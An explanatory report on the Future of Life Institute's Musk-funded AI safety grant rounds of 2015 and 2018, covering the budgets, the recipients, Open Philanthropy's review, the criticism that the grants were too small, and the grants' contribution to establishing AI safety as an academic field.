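# What the Musk-funded Future of Life Institute grants did for AI safety research

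## The donation, the two grant rounds and who received the money

In January 2015 Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla and SpaceX, pledged $10 million for AI safety research to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a Boston-based nonprofit then less than a year old. AI safety research aims to make AI systems do what people intend and to prevent them from causing serious harm. FLI gave out most of the money in two competitions, funding 37 projects in 2015 and ten in 2018. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, added money to the 2015 round and described that round as the first set of grants explicitly meant for mainstream academic work on AI safety.

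Few people worked on AI safety in 2014, and most of them belonged to a handful of small institutes. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of the bestseller *Superintelligence*, ran the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn had co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. A few AI professors had also taken an interest, and Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman had chaired a panel on long-term AI futures for the AAAI, the field's main American society. FLI, which Tallinn also helped found, had hardly started. Its 2014 tax return, on ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* page, records expenses of $22,410.

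### From a beach conference to a pledge

FLI's first large project was a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015, which Tallinn paid for and 79 people attended. The programme in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists all three founders of DeepMind, Google's Peter Norvig and the Berkeley professor Stuart Russell among the members of the organising committee. The organisers kept journalists out and barred participants from repeating each other's remarks without permission. Sessions dealt with jobs, law and the prospects for human-level AI. Musk spoke in one called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", about whether machines might improve themselves until they far surpassed people.

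The meeting produced an open letter and a document setting out research priorities. The signatories held that research on making AI "robust and beneficial" was important and timely, and that researchers could start on concrete problems immediately. More than 70 people had signed by 11 January. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), which announced the letter that day, identified three signatories as "AI safety researchers": Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser. Most of the others were AI scientists from universities and companies, which is why the letter was news. By the end of the year FLI counted 8,600 signatures.

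Musk made the pledge on 15 January. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important", he said in the press release that Siegel (2015) reprinted in part in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*. FLI has presented the letter as the cause of the gift ever since. The dates fit, but Musk was already involved in AI safety. He had spoken at the conference and was among the early signatories, and CSER (2015) welcomed the gift as coming from one of its own advisers.

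### The 2015 round

FLI published its request for proposals the same month. Its *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) describes a first wave of about $6 million. Project grants would be roughly $100,000 to $500,000 for up to three years, and centre grants, for a new institute on AI policy, would be $500,000 to $1.5 million. Applicants had to show that their work would make AI more robust or beneficial, rather than more capable. FLI prioritised work that would still matter if AI became far more capable than it was then. It also said that projects suited to its grants would generally be poor candidates for funding from the National Science Foundation, the military research agency DARPA or a company's research budget.

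For the first stage, which closed on 1 March, applicants had to send only a summary of 300 to 500 words (up to 1,000 for a centre), a rough budget and a CV. They did not need earlier publications on the subject, because FLI wanted to attract researchers who were new to it. About 300 applicants requested a total of $105 million, more than seventeen times the sum on offer. Reviewers screened the proposals, and FLI invited the better applicants to send full versions of up to 15 pages by 17 May. Outside experts reviewed these in confidence, and a panel met in late June to decide the awards. FLI announced the 37 winners on 1 July. Fortune (2015) reported that Daniel Dewey, a programme officer at FLI, oversaw the grants.

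Two conditions on Musk's money shaped the result. His contribution to this round could not exceed $6 million, and FLI had to pay it out evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. The second condition was awkward because applicants could ask for one, two or three years of support. If FLI had spent $500,000 on one-year projects and $1.5 million on three-year projects in the first year, the three-year projects would still have cost $1.5 million a year, leaving $500,000 unspent in each of the next two years. FLI would then have given away $5 million of the $6 million.

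Open Philanthropy's $1,186,000 eased both problems. Its programme officer Howie Lempel read the first-stage proposals with help from Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser and later a co-founder of Anthropic. Lempel concluded that $6 million would leave promising work unfunded, and around May Open Philanthropy told FLI to expect at least $1 million. Its staff sat in on the June panel and set the final sum high enough to fund every proposal the panel had ranked among the strongest. They also asked some applicants who had requested one or two years of funding to spread their budgets over a longer period, and many agreed.

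This account comes from Open Philanthropy's own page, which FLI's staff reviewed before publication, so it is not independent. Parts of it are still unflattering. Open Philanthropy found significantly fewer very strong first-stage proposals than it had expected from FLI's summary of the reviewers' opinions, and it attributed the difference to FLI being both its partner and a fundraiser.

Open Philanthropy gave two reasons for the grant, which any assessment of the programme has to consider separately. The first was the output of the extra projects. The second was field-building, which means spending to bring people, venues and standing to a research area, beyond the results of any one project. A grant can succeed at field-building even if its papers prove useless, provided that a professor new to AI safety keeps working on it or a rejected applicant is not discouraged.

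Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the grant. If a university would have paid for a project anyway, a grant to that project has little counterfactual impact, however good the research. Open Philanthropy thought it very unlikely that the extra projects would have won funding from this round without its help, but fairly likely that some would have found funding elsewhere. In its 2017 review, it claimed credit for only a small part of the round's wider benefits, since the round would have gone ahead without it.

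### Who received the money

The largest award by far, 22% of the total, went to Bostrom for a joint Oxford-Cambridge centre on AI policy. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* lists it at $1,500,000, the most the rules allowed. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) gives £1 million, about the same at that summer's exchange rate, and confirms that it was the programme's largest grant.

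Russell received $342,727 for work on aligning AI systems with human values, the largest grant outside the centre. Benja Fallenstein at MIRI received $250,000 to build simplified mathematical models of very capable AI, including systems that would not resist their programmers' attempts to correct them. Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University, then president of the AAAI, received $200,000 for methods that let a system recognise situations its designers did not anticipate, then act cautiously or ask a person for help. Heather Roff at the University of Denver received $136,918 to study what "meaningful human control" of autonomous weapons would require. Katja Grace's AI Impacts, a project at MIRI that gathers evidence on when human-level AI might arrive, received $49,310.

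The smallest award was $20,000, and the median was $125,000. Ten of the 32 project grants were below $100,000, the rough lower end given in the call for proposals. FLI had told finalists that cheaper proposals were more likely to be funded.

Grants made out to the existing institutes, MIRI and the Oxford-Cambridge centre, came to about $1.8 million, or 27% of the total, and most of the rest went to university researchers in computer science, law, economics and philosophy. Much of the money went to people FLI already knew. Thirteen of the 37 lead investigators appear in the group photograph from the Puerto Rico conference, and their projects received $3.3 million, almost exactly half of the total. Three of the thirteen, Bostrom, Russell and the computer scientist Francesca Rossi, sat on FLI's scientific advisory board. This doesn't prove favouritism, because the conference had gathered the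 academics most interested in the subject, the proposals went through outside review, and Open Philanthropy's staff, who watched the panel at work, thought it had judged on quality. But because these thirteen were already discussing AI risk, the grants brought fewer newcomers into the field than the figure of 37 teams suggests.

Published totals for the round differ. FLI's press release, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015), gives "about $7 million". The 2015 annual report gives $7.1 million in some places and $7 million in another. FLI's current page on the round, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives $6.5 million. The 37 amounts in the annual report add up to $6,704,830, which matches none of these totals.

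FLI does not explain the differences on these pages. The $7.1 million figure probably reflects the money available, which was Musk's $6 million plus Open Philanthropy's $1,186,000. "About $7 million" is a fair rounding of the list's total. The $6.5 million may be what the teams eventually received, since the list gives only "recommended" amounts and FLI made later instalments depend on progress, but this is a guess. The itemised sum is the best figure for what FLI decided to award.

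### The 2018 round

When FLI announced the first winners, it planned to spend the remaining $4 million on whichever areas proved most promising. It opened the second competition in December 2017 and narrowed the subject to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across the whole range of mental tasks. FLI chose this focus because research on the safety of nearer-term systems was by then "more firmly established", according to its *2017 Annual Report* (2018).

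The 2018 round was smaller and more competitive than the 2015 round. The Future of Life Institute's *2018 Annual Report* reports that 181 teams requested a total of $47 million. Ten teams won grants, about one in eighteen, compared with one in eight in 2015. *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (Conn, 2018) lists the awards, which total $2,000,036.

Allan Dafoe's Governance of AI Programme and Marcus Hutter of the Australian National University received the most, $276,000 each. Dafoe's team proposed to study Chinese AI policy, relations between governments and AI companies, and ways to verify that parties keep to agreements about AI. Hutter wanted to extend a mathematical theory of general intelligence to study how people could control an agent smarter than themselves. The Anh Han at Teesside University received $224,747 to model a race between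 AI developers using evolutionary game theory, and to find which rewards or penalties would keep them from skimping on safety. Owain Evans at Oxford, one of two people to win in both rounds, received $225,000 to test whether people can solve hard problems by splitting them into many small, mostly independent pieces. One proposal for supervising very capable AI depends on this kind of reasoning.

### How much of the $10 million the record accounts for

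Conn states that both rounds came out of Musk's original pledge. With the itemised awards and Open Philanthropy's share, the sum is simple.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Awards in the 2015 round | $6,704,830 |
| Awards in the 2018 round | $2,000,036 |
| Both rounds | $8,704,866 |
| Less Open Philanthropy's contribution | $1,186,000 |
| Awards from Musk's money | $7,518,866 |
| Musk's pledge | $10,000,000 |
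| Difference | $2,481,134 |

About three-quarters of the pledge can be traced to grants, which leaves a gap of about $2.5 million, or between $2.1 million and $2.7 million using FLI's rounded totals for 2015. Almost exactly $2 million of the gap arose because FLI had $4 million left for later rounds and awarded only half of it in 2018. The other $481,000 is the part of Musk's $6 million that the 2015 awards did not use. The rule about even yearly payments would produce this kind of shortfall.

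There is no public record of what happened to the $2.5 million. The Future of Life Institute's *Finances* page mentions that Musk funded the grant programme but gives no breakdown. ProPublica's summaries of FLI's tax returns do not separate one donor's money from another's, and they may leave some of it out. FLI reported spending $2.9 million in 2015, but its tax return for that year shows expenses of $1.7 million, most likely because some grants never passed through FLI's books. The call for proposals had said that the money would be held in a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which would make the grants directly. A donor-advised fund is an account from which the foundation makes grants on someone else's advice.

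Records of Musk's giving do not settle the matter either. Inside Philanthropy's *Musk Foundation* profile reports that his foundation gave FLI the full $10 million in 2015. But *All the causes Elon Musk's foundation has donated money to since 2002* (Coren, 2020), a Quartz review of nearly two decades of the foundation's tax filings, puts its average giving at $493,801 a year from 2002 to 2015. That is about $6.9 million in total, too little to include a $10 million gift. Musk presumably paid another way, perhaps directly into the donor-advised fund.

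The balance may have stayed in that fund, or Musk may never have paid it. FLI was not holding all of it, since its net assets at the end of 2018 were $1.2 million. Running the competitions seems to have cost too little to explain the gap. Open Philanthropy gave FLI $100,000 in May 2017 mainly to organise another call for proposals, according to Longterm Wiki's copy of the grant record. Donor-advised funds do not have to disclose whose money went where, so only FLI, Musk or the Silicon Valley foundation could say for certain.

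## The co-funder's review, and the charge that the grants were too many and too small

The main assessment of the 2015 projects is Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute*, published about a year and a half after the teams began work. Open Philanthropy's staff asked whether they had taken part in the selection as they had hoped, and whether the round had brought the benefits they expected. They also asked which projects had been funded because of Open Philanthropy, how those projects were going, and what they had learned from the round.

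The staff based their review on their own impressions of the selection, a brief look at the projects and, for a few, the first-year reports that grantees had to submit. Grantees wrote those reports knowing that their next instalment depended on progress. The staff stressed that they had not evaluated the projects in depth and had low confidence in many of their judgements. They also avoided naming most projects, to protect researchers' reputations, so outsiders cannot check each verdict.

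The review was not independent either. FLI's staff read it before publication. Several of its judgements are those of Daniel Dewey, who by 2017 was Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk. Dewey had helped run the round while a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, whose director, Bostrom, won the largest grant. Open Philanthropy also funded FLI. It gave $100,000 for general support in 2016 and made a grant for the next call for proposals in May 2017, a month after the review. Dewey was later the investigator for another $100,000 grant from Open Philanthropy to FLI.

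Open Philanthropy also had personal ties to some of the applicants. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), a fuller version of Open Philanthropy's original write-up, lists them (GiveWell, a charity evaluator, helped create Open Philanthropy). Five applicants had worked or were working at the Future of Humanity Institute, where the GiveWell analyst Nick Beckstead was a research associate. Another applicant was a paid scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy. Most of these ties would tend to make a reviewer kinder, so the unfavourable findings deserve more trust than the favourable ones.

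### How the projects sorted out

The staff described five groups of projects. One label refers to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. Many of its members worry about AI. Another label refers to the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning skills and ran a summer programme called SPARC.

| Group | Projects | Open Philanthropy's view of their worth | Would they have happened without the round? |
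|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the field's growth | 4 | Particularly likely to help | No view given |
| Other promising projects | 9 | Might have funded them itself | Unlikely |
| Policy and strategy | 6 | Would probably not have funded them | Somewhat likely for at least some |
| People and groups in effective altruism | 8 | Minor benefit from association with the other projects | Somewhat likely, in similar form |
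| CFAR and SPARC | 2 | Likely to be valuable; it later funded both | No view given |

The counts add up to 29 projects, or fewer if any project belonged to two groups, so at least eight of the 37 got no description. Since the staff listed the promising projects and gave reasons for doubting others, the missing ones probably made little impression, but they may have been hard to judge after one year.

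Open Philanthropy thought well of thirteen research projects, about a third of the total, and said explicitly of only nine that they probably would not have existed without this round. That may be a good result for a first attempt at funding a new subject, but the review includes no comparison with any other research programme, so we can't tell.

A count of projects also leaves out how much money each one received. CFAR and SPARC together received $199,807, or 3% of the awards, according to the list in the Future of Life Institute's annual report. Bostrom's centre received 22%. The centre could be classed as either a policy project or a project from the effective altruism community, and Open Philanthropy did not say how it had classed it. If Open Philanthropy put the centre in either group, the projects that drew a lukewarm verdict took a much larger share of the money than their number suggests.

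Another weakness of the low opinion of the policy projects is that Open Philanthropy had little basis for predicting which of them would turn out to matter. In a talk the same year, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, Dewey (2017) said that Open Philanthropy was "not really sure how to build this field", meaning the study of how governments and companies should respond to advanced AI. It had found no academic discipline whose members already had the right mix of skills, and its own grants in the area were experiments.

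Whether someone "would have done similar work anyway" is also harder to settle than the table suggests. Kaj Sotala, who won the smallest award, discussed applying in a LessWrong thread, *Request for proposals for Musk/FLI grants*. Sotala had already written a paper on the project's idea, which was to have AI systems learn concepts, and so values, in the way people do. But Sotala had doubts about being technically able to do it, was also considering work in rationality training and community-building, and noted that a first-stage application carried no commitment. So although the idea came before the grant, Sotala might well have spent the year on something else without the call for proposals.

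### What Open Philanthropy's own part changed

About eight of the 37 projects were below the funding line when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute, so they needed the extra money. That number is plausible, because its $1,186,000 contribution divided by eight is about $148,000, and the average award outside Bostrom's centre was about $145,000. Based on the first-year reports, Open Philanthropy's staff thought six of the eight had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected.

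Six out of eight is encouraging, because it suggests that the panel still had competent applicants when Musk's money ran out. But "fairly well" refers to the researchers' own accounts of their progress after a year, and a project can keep to its plan without finding anything useful. The staff also thought FLI might have funded some of the eight anyway by cutting everyone else's budget, in which case the extra money partly paid for larger grants rather than additional ones.

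Separately, Dario Amodei sat on the review panel and argued for 11 first-stage proposals that, in the staff's impression, would otherwise have gone no further. Ten advanced to the second stage. Four of those won grants, the panel rejected four, and the other two were either rejected or withdrawn. Open Philanthropy claimed most of the credit for the four winners and took their success as a sign that Amodei's presence had helped.

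That inference is weak because Amodei sat on the panel whose approval is supposed to show that he chose well. The budget was also limited, so the panel would presumably have funded other proposals if he hadn't put forward his four. His contribution was the difference in quality between his four and those other proposals, which nobody has measured. The staff also didn't say how many of his four were among the eight marginal projects. At most, Open Philanthropy's involvement determined whether about twelve projects received grants.

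Howie Lempel did the administrative work. He redesigned budgets to fit the three-year payment rule, which the staff thought had saved some value across about ten projects, and he passed applicants' complaints on to FLI. Lempel believed the benefits of taking part were worth the $1,186,000, but he was less confident that they were worth the substantial time he had spent. Running many small grants this way takes a lot of staff time, because a $50,000 project's budget can need as much attention as a $500,000 project's.

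### The pressure to ask for less

Open Philanthropy had criticized the size of the grants in August 2015, in an otherwise warm write-up. Its staff praised the panel's decisions and thought the biggest risk was that the research would prove useless, as any AI safety work might at that stage. They saw some risk that attention to the subject would lead to counterproductive regulation. They found FLI's reliance on volunteers somewhat risky and noted that it had no publicity professional. They also thought FLI had rushed the application process and left some applicants unsure what research was eligible. Worst for the applicants, FLI had pushed them to cut their budgets.

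GiveWell reproduces the email in which FLI urged applicants to "do whatever you can to lower your project's budget". FLI expected a much higher success rate for projects costing $250,000 than for those costing $500,000, and a significantly higher rate again for those costing $100,000. It reasoned that reviewers with so many good applications would prefer many small projects to a few large ones.

FLI allowed universities to take no more than 15% for overheads, so its money went further than a federal grant of the same size. If a university normally adds 50% to the direct cost of research, $250,000 from FLI buys about as much research as $320,000 from a funder that pays the usual rate. FLI also suggested that winners of small grants could use their success to secure follow-up money, which it hoped to offer soon. But the next call for proposals came two and a half years later, and only two of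 the 37 lead investigators, Owain Evans and Stefano Ermon of Stanford, won again.

The advice seems to have worked. Russell's project grant, the largest, fell well short of the advertised maximum, and only two others exceeded $250,000. In 2017 Open Philanthropy was "somewhat surprised" by how cheap the projects were. Many ran for three years on an average of around $60,000 a year, less than it would have expected one graduate student to cost. The typical project may have had even less. Three years at $60,000 is $180,000, almost exactly the average of all 37 awards, but the award to Bostrom's centre inflates that average. The others averaged $145,000, which would give a three-year project about $48,000 a year.

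Small grants suited some recipients. In *New funding for AI Impacts*, Grace (2015) reported that $49,310 from FLI and $8,700 from the Future of Humanity Institute would pay for a part-time researcher until September 2016, with a little left for workshops and the website. But a professor who has to support a doctoral student for several years cannot do much with that amount.

Several applicants told Open Philanthropy that they were considering withdrawing because the grants were too small to justify a long proposal. They stayed in, but some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between the stages. Open Philanthropy suspected that budget pressure was partly to blame, but never got to ask. It also thought the pressure might help explain why deep learning was under-represented. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, was already at the forefront of AI research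 in 2015. Only one of the 37 project titles mentions deep networks. It belongs to Fuxin Li's $121,642 project at Georgia Tech on predicting when such a network will be wrong. Titles are a crude guide, but since deep learning went on to produce today's leading systems, this looks like the programme's most serious gap. It is unknown how much of the gap the budgets caused, since researchers in such a fashionable area may have had easier money available.

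Few critics outside Open Philanthropy made the charge in writing, apart from passing remarks in online discussions. Some applicants objected at the time to FLI's decision to lower the average grant to fund more projects, but their objections are recorded only in Open Philanthropy's summary. The charge therefore comes mainly from one organisation, which had read the proposals and helped pay for the grants it was criticising.

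The grants were small mainly because there was not much money, which also limited how far FLI could have enlarged them by being choosier. The 13 smallest awards, all of $100,000 or less, totalled $861,060. If FLI had turned down all 13, more than a third of its projects, it could have raised the other 23 grants outside the centre by about $37,000 each, or a fifth. To give every team $500,000, it would have had to fund only ten teams plus the centre.

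### Relabelling

Open Philanthropy's staff became "somewhat more concerned" about relabelling, in which researchers present work they are already doing as AI safety to win grants. Nanotechnology had the same problem. When the United States earmarked $2.4 billion for the field, Eric Drexler, who had popularised the term, complained in *Nano a Gigantic Label* (2003) that scientists were applying it to work they had been doing for decades.

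FLI's sums were far less tempting, but small grants carry another risk: one that cannot pay for a new student is easier to spend on existing research than on a new line of work. FLI had some protection against this because full proposals had to explain how the work fitted into the applicant's current research and list the applicant's other funding, which let reviewers look for overlap. By the second round, FLI was also warning applicants directly. The Future of Life Institute's *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* (2017) called the practice "fishing for money", and FLI promised not to fund such proposals or renew any that slipped through.

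No one has published a count of relabelled projects, and they are hard to identify. Long Ouyang of Theiss Research received $99,750 to improve software that writes programs from a user's examples. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, such software tends to return answers that are literally correct but unhelpful, and the project would use models of how people infer intentions from one another's words. Getting a machine to do what its user means is an AI safety problem, but a researcher might also study it with no interest in AI risk, and readers can't tell the motive from an abstract. Motive may not matter much if the work is useful. The harm comes when a grant doesn't change the research, and Open Philanthropy did not say how often it thought that had happened.

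Open Philanthropy tried to address this problem in its own grantmaking by working more closely with researchers. Dewey explained in the 2017 talk that its interests were unusual and a little difficult to communicate, so its staff spent a lot of time with professors and students before settling on a project. It gave large grants to a few senior academics, including Russell and the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, and smaller planning grants to others while the conversations went on. That much contact isn't possible in an open competition with 300 applicants.

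### Breadth as a deliberate choice

The best defence of the 2015 round is that nobody knew which research would matter. Open Philanthropy argued in its original write-up that it was too early to be confident about which directions would prove important once AI became powerful enough to be dangerous. It hoped to bring in experts from many backgrounds, and was pleased that the proposals differed from one another and from earlier work. It favoured some directions, such as making AI systems' reasoning visible and teaching them to recognise their own uncertainty, but with low confidence.

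Later events give this argument some support. Paul Christiano, then at Berkeley, received only $50,000 to study systems that act as a human overseer would have wanted, without the overseer's constant attention. By 2017 Dewey was calling a related idea, having an AI system learn from people's ratings of its behaviour, a very promising direction. Companies now routinely train chatbots this way. There is no evidence that FLI's $50,000 led to that method, but a panel that concentrated its money on the obvious leaders of 2015 could easily have passed over the method's origins.

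Uncertainty about which research directions are promising is a good reason to fund many of them, but a much weaker reason to give each team less than it needs, because an underfunded project is a poor test of its direction.

The 2018 round looks at first like an admission that the first had been too scattered.

| | 2015 round | 2018 round |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | 37 | 10 |
| Advertised size of project grants | $100,000 to $500,000 | $50,000 to $400,000 |
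| Average award | $181,000 ($145,000 without the centre) | $200,000 |
| Median award | $125,000 | $222,000 |
| Largest award, leaving out the centre | $342,727 | $276,000 |
| Share expected to go to computer science | About 50% | About 70% |

FLI gave a different reason for the change. It had planned since 2015 to narrow its focus somewhat, and in the second call it argued that many of the institutions and funders new to AI safety were working on the problems of existing systems. It chose AGI to fill the gap they had left, so it could still have thought that breadth was right in 2015.

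The grants got larger, but not by enough to resolve the complaint. A $200,000 award over three years comes to about $67,000 a year, still roughly the cost of one student. FLI continued to encourage tight budgets and warned that an excessive request could price a proposal "out of the market". The ten winners' subjects still ranged from Chinese AI policy to teamwork among robots.

Later funders have kept the broad open call and put much more money behind it. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* set aside roughly $40 million for grants of many sizes over five months, and encouraged applications from people who had "barely thought about" the listed topics. The British government's AI Security Institute, UK AISI, chose 60 teams for the first awards of an alignment programme it launched in July 2025 with more than £15 million. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Coefficient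 Giving, Open Philanthropy's successor, calls it "a feature of our approach, not a bug" that its early grantees disagreed about both the dangers of AI and the remedies.

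## Whether the grants made AI safety an accepted academic subject

One of Open Philanthropy's two reasons for adding money to the 2015 round was to build the field. In 2017 it claimed that the round had prompted AI researchers in neighbouring areas to consider what they could do on safety. It also believed the round had made the subject look more legitimate and necessary, and had opened lines of research that others might extend. Its staff were uncertain how large any of these effects were.

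Before 2015, a computer scientist who worried about dangerous AI had almost nowhere to apply for money and risked looking eccentric. The grants are said to have changed this because they had a public call, confidential outside reviewers and annual reports, so a university could treat them like any others. The Future of Life Institute calls the round the "first peer-reviewed grants program" aimed at keeping AI safe, ethical and beneficial.

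FLI's review of the year, *2015* (Conn, 2015), cited a Washington Post article from that week which argued that the "beneficial AI movement" had gone mainstream in 2015, and FLI was proud to have helped. But it credited the change to the Puerto Rico conference more than to the grants. FLI wrote that few AI researchers had been thinking about safety before the conference, and that by the end "essentially everyone had signed the open letter". Musk's money came afterwards, to pay for research the signatories had already endorsed.

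Some people noticed at the time that AI safety research was growing. In *Why I'm donating to MIRI this year*, Cotton-Barratt (2016) wrote that two or three years earlier the priority had seemed to be building an academic field tied to mainstream AI research, which MIRI was poorly placed to do. By November 2016 others were building it, and the work was "scaling up quite quickly". The post gave four examples: FLI's grants, the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a new centre at Berkeley, and safety teams at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. MIRI's more abstract research was now a smaller share of all the work on AI safety, so it looked like a better use of a donation. A former MIRI executive who had moved to Open Philanthropy replied with much the same view of the field.

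Cotton-Barratt had a stake in FLI's grants. *AI Researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt* (Kumar, 2016) lists a recommended award of $119,670 from the 2015 round for a project on which AI safety work matters most. Still, the post argued for giving to MIRI, and it did not single out FLI's grants among its four examples.

### What the papers, workshops and government programmes show

By early 2017 FLI was reporting 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops from the round. That is a little over one paper per project after a year and a half, which is respectable given how slowly academics publish. But the count includes any papers grantees would have written anyway, and relabelling other work as AI safety would inflate it.

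The workshop figure is looser because it covers events that grantees "organized and/or participated in", so a talk at somebody else's meeting could count. Some FLI grants were also specifically for holding workshops. The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, proposed a series of three for experts who were often unaware of one another's work. The total shows that grantees were active, but not how many attendees were new to the subject or how many came back to it.

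One workshop matters more than the total. Jacob Steinhardt ran it in 2016, with support from the grant, at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), a major AI conference. According to Conn, FLI had run a booth there a year earlier, where Richard Mallah talked to hundreds of researchers about safety. A workshop on the programme is a better sign of acceptance than a booth. Open Philanthropy thought the workshop had helped the field, though Steinhardt was one of its technical advisers. The workshop was clearly linked to the grant money, but it was one of many at the conference.

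The National Science Foundation (NSF) offers potentially stronger evidence, because it spends public money and had no stake in FLI's success. It issued a letter inviting proposals on "self-monitoring and self-assessing" intelligent systems, which can check their own behaviour. Stuart Russell had urged the agency to include some language similar to FLI's call for proposals. FLI had told applicants that the NSF would generally not fund the kind of project FLI wanted, so a similar call from the NSF would have been a real change.

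But the link to the grants is weak. Open Philanthropy understood that an NSF programme director, Hector Munoz-Avila, had contacted Russell partly because of the open letter, which came out before Musk's pledge. It did not know whether the call for proposals had played any part. Its staff concluded that academics such as Russell might have more influence over government research calls than the staff had expected.

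The link to DARPA's programme on "explainable artificial intelligence" is weaker still. Open Philanthropy suspected that interest and press coverage around the FLI round might have contributed to the programme, but acknowledged that it had no specific information about a causal connection. DARPA also had an obvious reason of its own to fund such work, since soldiers and analysts need to know why a system recommends something before they act on it. Without better evidence, the programme should not count in the grants' favour.

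Open Philanthropy's staff also had the impression that press coverage of AI risk had become more accurate and more sympathetic to the people worried about it. They didn't know how much the tone had shifted or whether the grants had contributed.

### Four grants and what came of them

Russell, who received $342,727, already sat on FLI's advisory board and did not need to be persuaded that AI safety mattered. By November 2016, as Cotton-Barratt noted, Open Philanthropy had given more than $5 million to establish the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which Russell went on to lead. That was over fourteen times FLI's award. FLI's money may have helped Russell's group start sooner, but most of what the centre did later should be credited to Open Philanthropy.

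AI Impacts received far less money but may have done more for the subject's standing. Its proposal focused on comparing the brain's computing power with that of supercomputers and collecting historical cases of sudden technological progress. The project became best known, however, for a 2016 survey that asked machine-learning researchers when they expected human-level AI and how it might turn out. The median respondent put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5%, which made it harder to dismiss the worry as limited to a few institutes.

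Other grantees soon used the survey. The abstract for Allan Dafoe's governance programme, in the Future of Life Institute's *2018 AGI Safety Grant Program*, cites a "recent survey" with this result as a reason for studying the subject. Dafoe and Owain Evans had helped write the survey. AI Impacts ran new versions in 2022 and 2023, the second with more than 2,700 respondents. FLI's small grant was only part of the original survey's funding, so FLI can claim only part of the credit for it.

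Evans's research changed course between the two grants. The 2015 project was about inferring human values from what people do, which is difficult because people make mistakes and act on false beliefs. By 2018 Evans was describing existing approaches as "arguably not safely scalable", including inverse reinforcement learning, which works out a person's goals from their behaviour. Evans's concern was that an AI system might stop being aligned with people once it became more capable than the person overseeing it.

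The second project therefore examined an idea of Paul Christiano's, iterated distillation and amplification. A person supervises an AI system with help from the system's previous version, which the person can consult as often as needed. The person and the helper together are slow but should be more capable than the system they are training. That system then becomes the helper for the next round. Nobody could test this directly with the AI of 2018, so Evans's experiments on splitting up hard problems used people in place of AI systems.

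Christiano's own 2015 grant was partly about how a person could oversee a system working in areas "too complex for them to reason about unaided". So one first-round grantee worked on a problem, and another later tested a solution to it. Field-building is supposed to produce this kind of result, although the two might have found each other without FLI. Evans went on to lead Truthful AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley.

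According to the abstract for Dafoe's programme, safe AGI would require institutions that did not yet exist, and the need to design them had "inspired very little academic work". The planned work included publications, workshops and consultations with leading figures in AI and policy. By the time the Oxford institute that had housed the programme closed in 2024, the programme had become an independent nonprofit, the Centre for the Governance of AI, and Dafoe had moved to Google DeepMind.

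All four lines of work survived, which is a good record for early grants. But Evans and Dafoe ended up outside universities and AI Impacts was never part of one, so only Russell's group became an established academic centre. The grants seem to have done more to keep people in AI safety than to establish the subject in academic departments.

### Other explanations

Several other developments were making the subject respectable, and some began in 2014, before FLI had awarded any grants. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out that year. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a handbook chapter by Campos and Schiff on the funding of this work, credits the book with substantially raising awareness of AI risk. *Timeline of AI safety* also dates the growth in mainstream attention to 2014, and mentions Musk, Stephen Hawking and the film *Ex Machina*.

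In a talk published by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), Jaan Tallinn recalled that CSER's name, Cambridge University's credibility and a distinguished advisory board "pretty much took care of the reputational problem". He joked that the centre's main contribution was an answer to the question "existential risks? says who?" Tallinn co-founded both CSER and FLI, so he had no obvious reason to favour one over the other.

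The effects of the conference and the open letter are harder to separate from those of the grants. They drew the signatures and the headlines, and the only documented connection to the NSF is through the letter. But signing a letter takes a professor almost no effort, while a grant requires a proposal, a budget and a year or more of work. It can also pay a student, who then has a reason to stay in the subject. The letter probably had more effect on what researchers were willing to say in public, and the grants on what a few dozen of them worked on.

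*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gave machine-learning researchers questions they could study with their usual methods, such as how to stop a system from causing damage as a side effect of its task. Campos and Schiff single it out as an example of the empirical research that brought AI safety into mainstream academia, and they attribute much of that research to OpenAI. Their only comment on Musk's gift to FLI is that it brought funding and visibility.

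But the paper had some ties to the FLI round. Dario Amodei, its first author, had sat on FLI's review panel. Of his co-authors, Christiano held an FLI grant and Steinhardt ran the ICML workshop. All three were already interested in the subject, so they might well have written the paper anyway. Their overlapping roles make it impossible to divide the credit neatly and show how few people were involved.

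Progress in AI may matter more than any of these. Campos and Schiff date the move "from niche to mainstream" to the years after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, seven years after FLI celebrated the same shift. Chatbots let anyone with an internet connection see AI's failures, and companies had to address those failures to sell their products. Researchers would have studied them even without FLI's grants.

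AI ethics grew out of the older fields of engineering and computing ethics, and concerns about autonomous weapons, job losses and biased algorithms drove its growth from the 2000s. FLI funded work on some of these subjects, including Heather Roff's study of autonomous weapons and a summit on AI and employment. Counting this work as AI safety makes the field look larger and more accepted, but academics were already studying these questions without FLI's encouragement. The claim that the grants made AI safety an accepted academic subject is more plausible if it is limited to research on very capable future systems.

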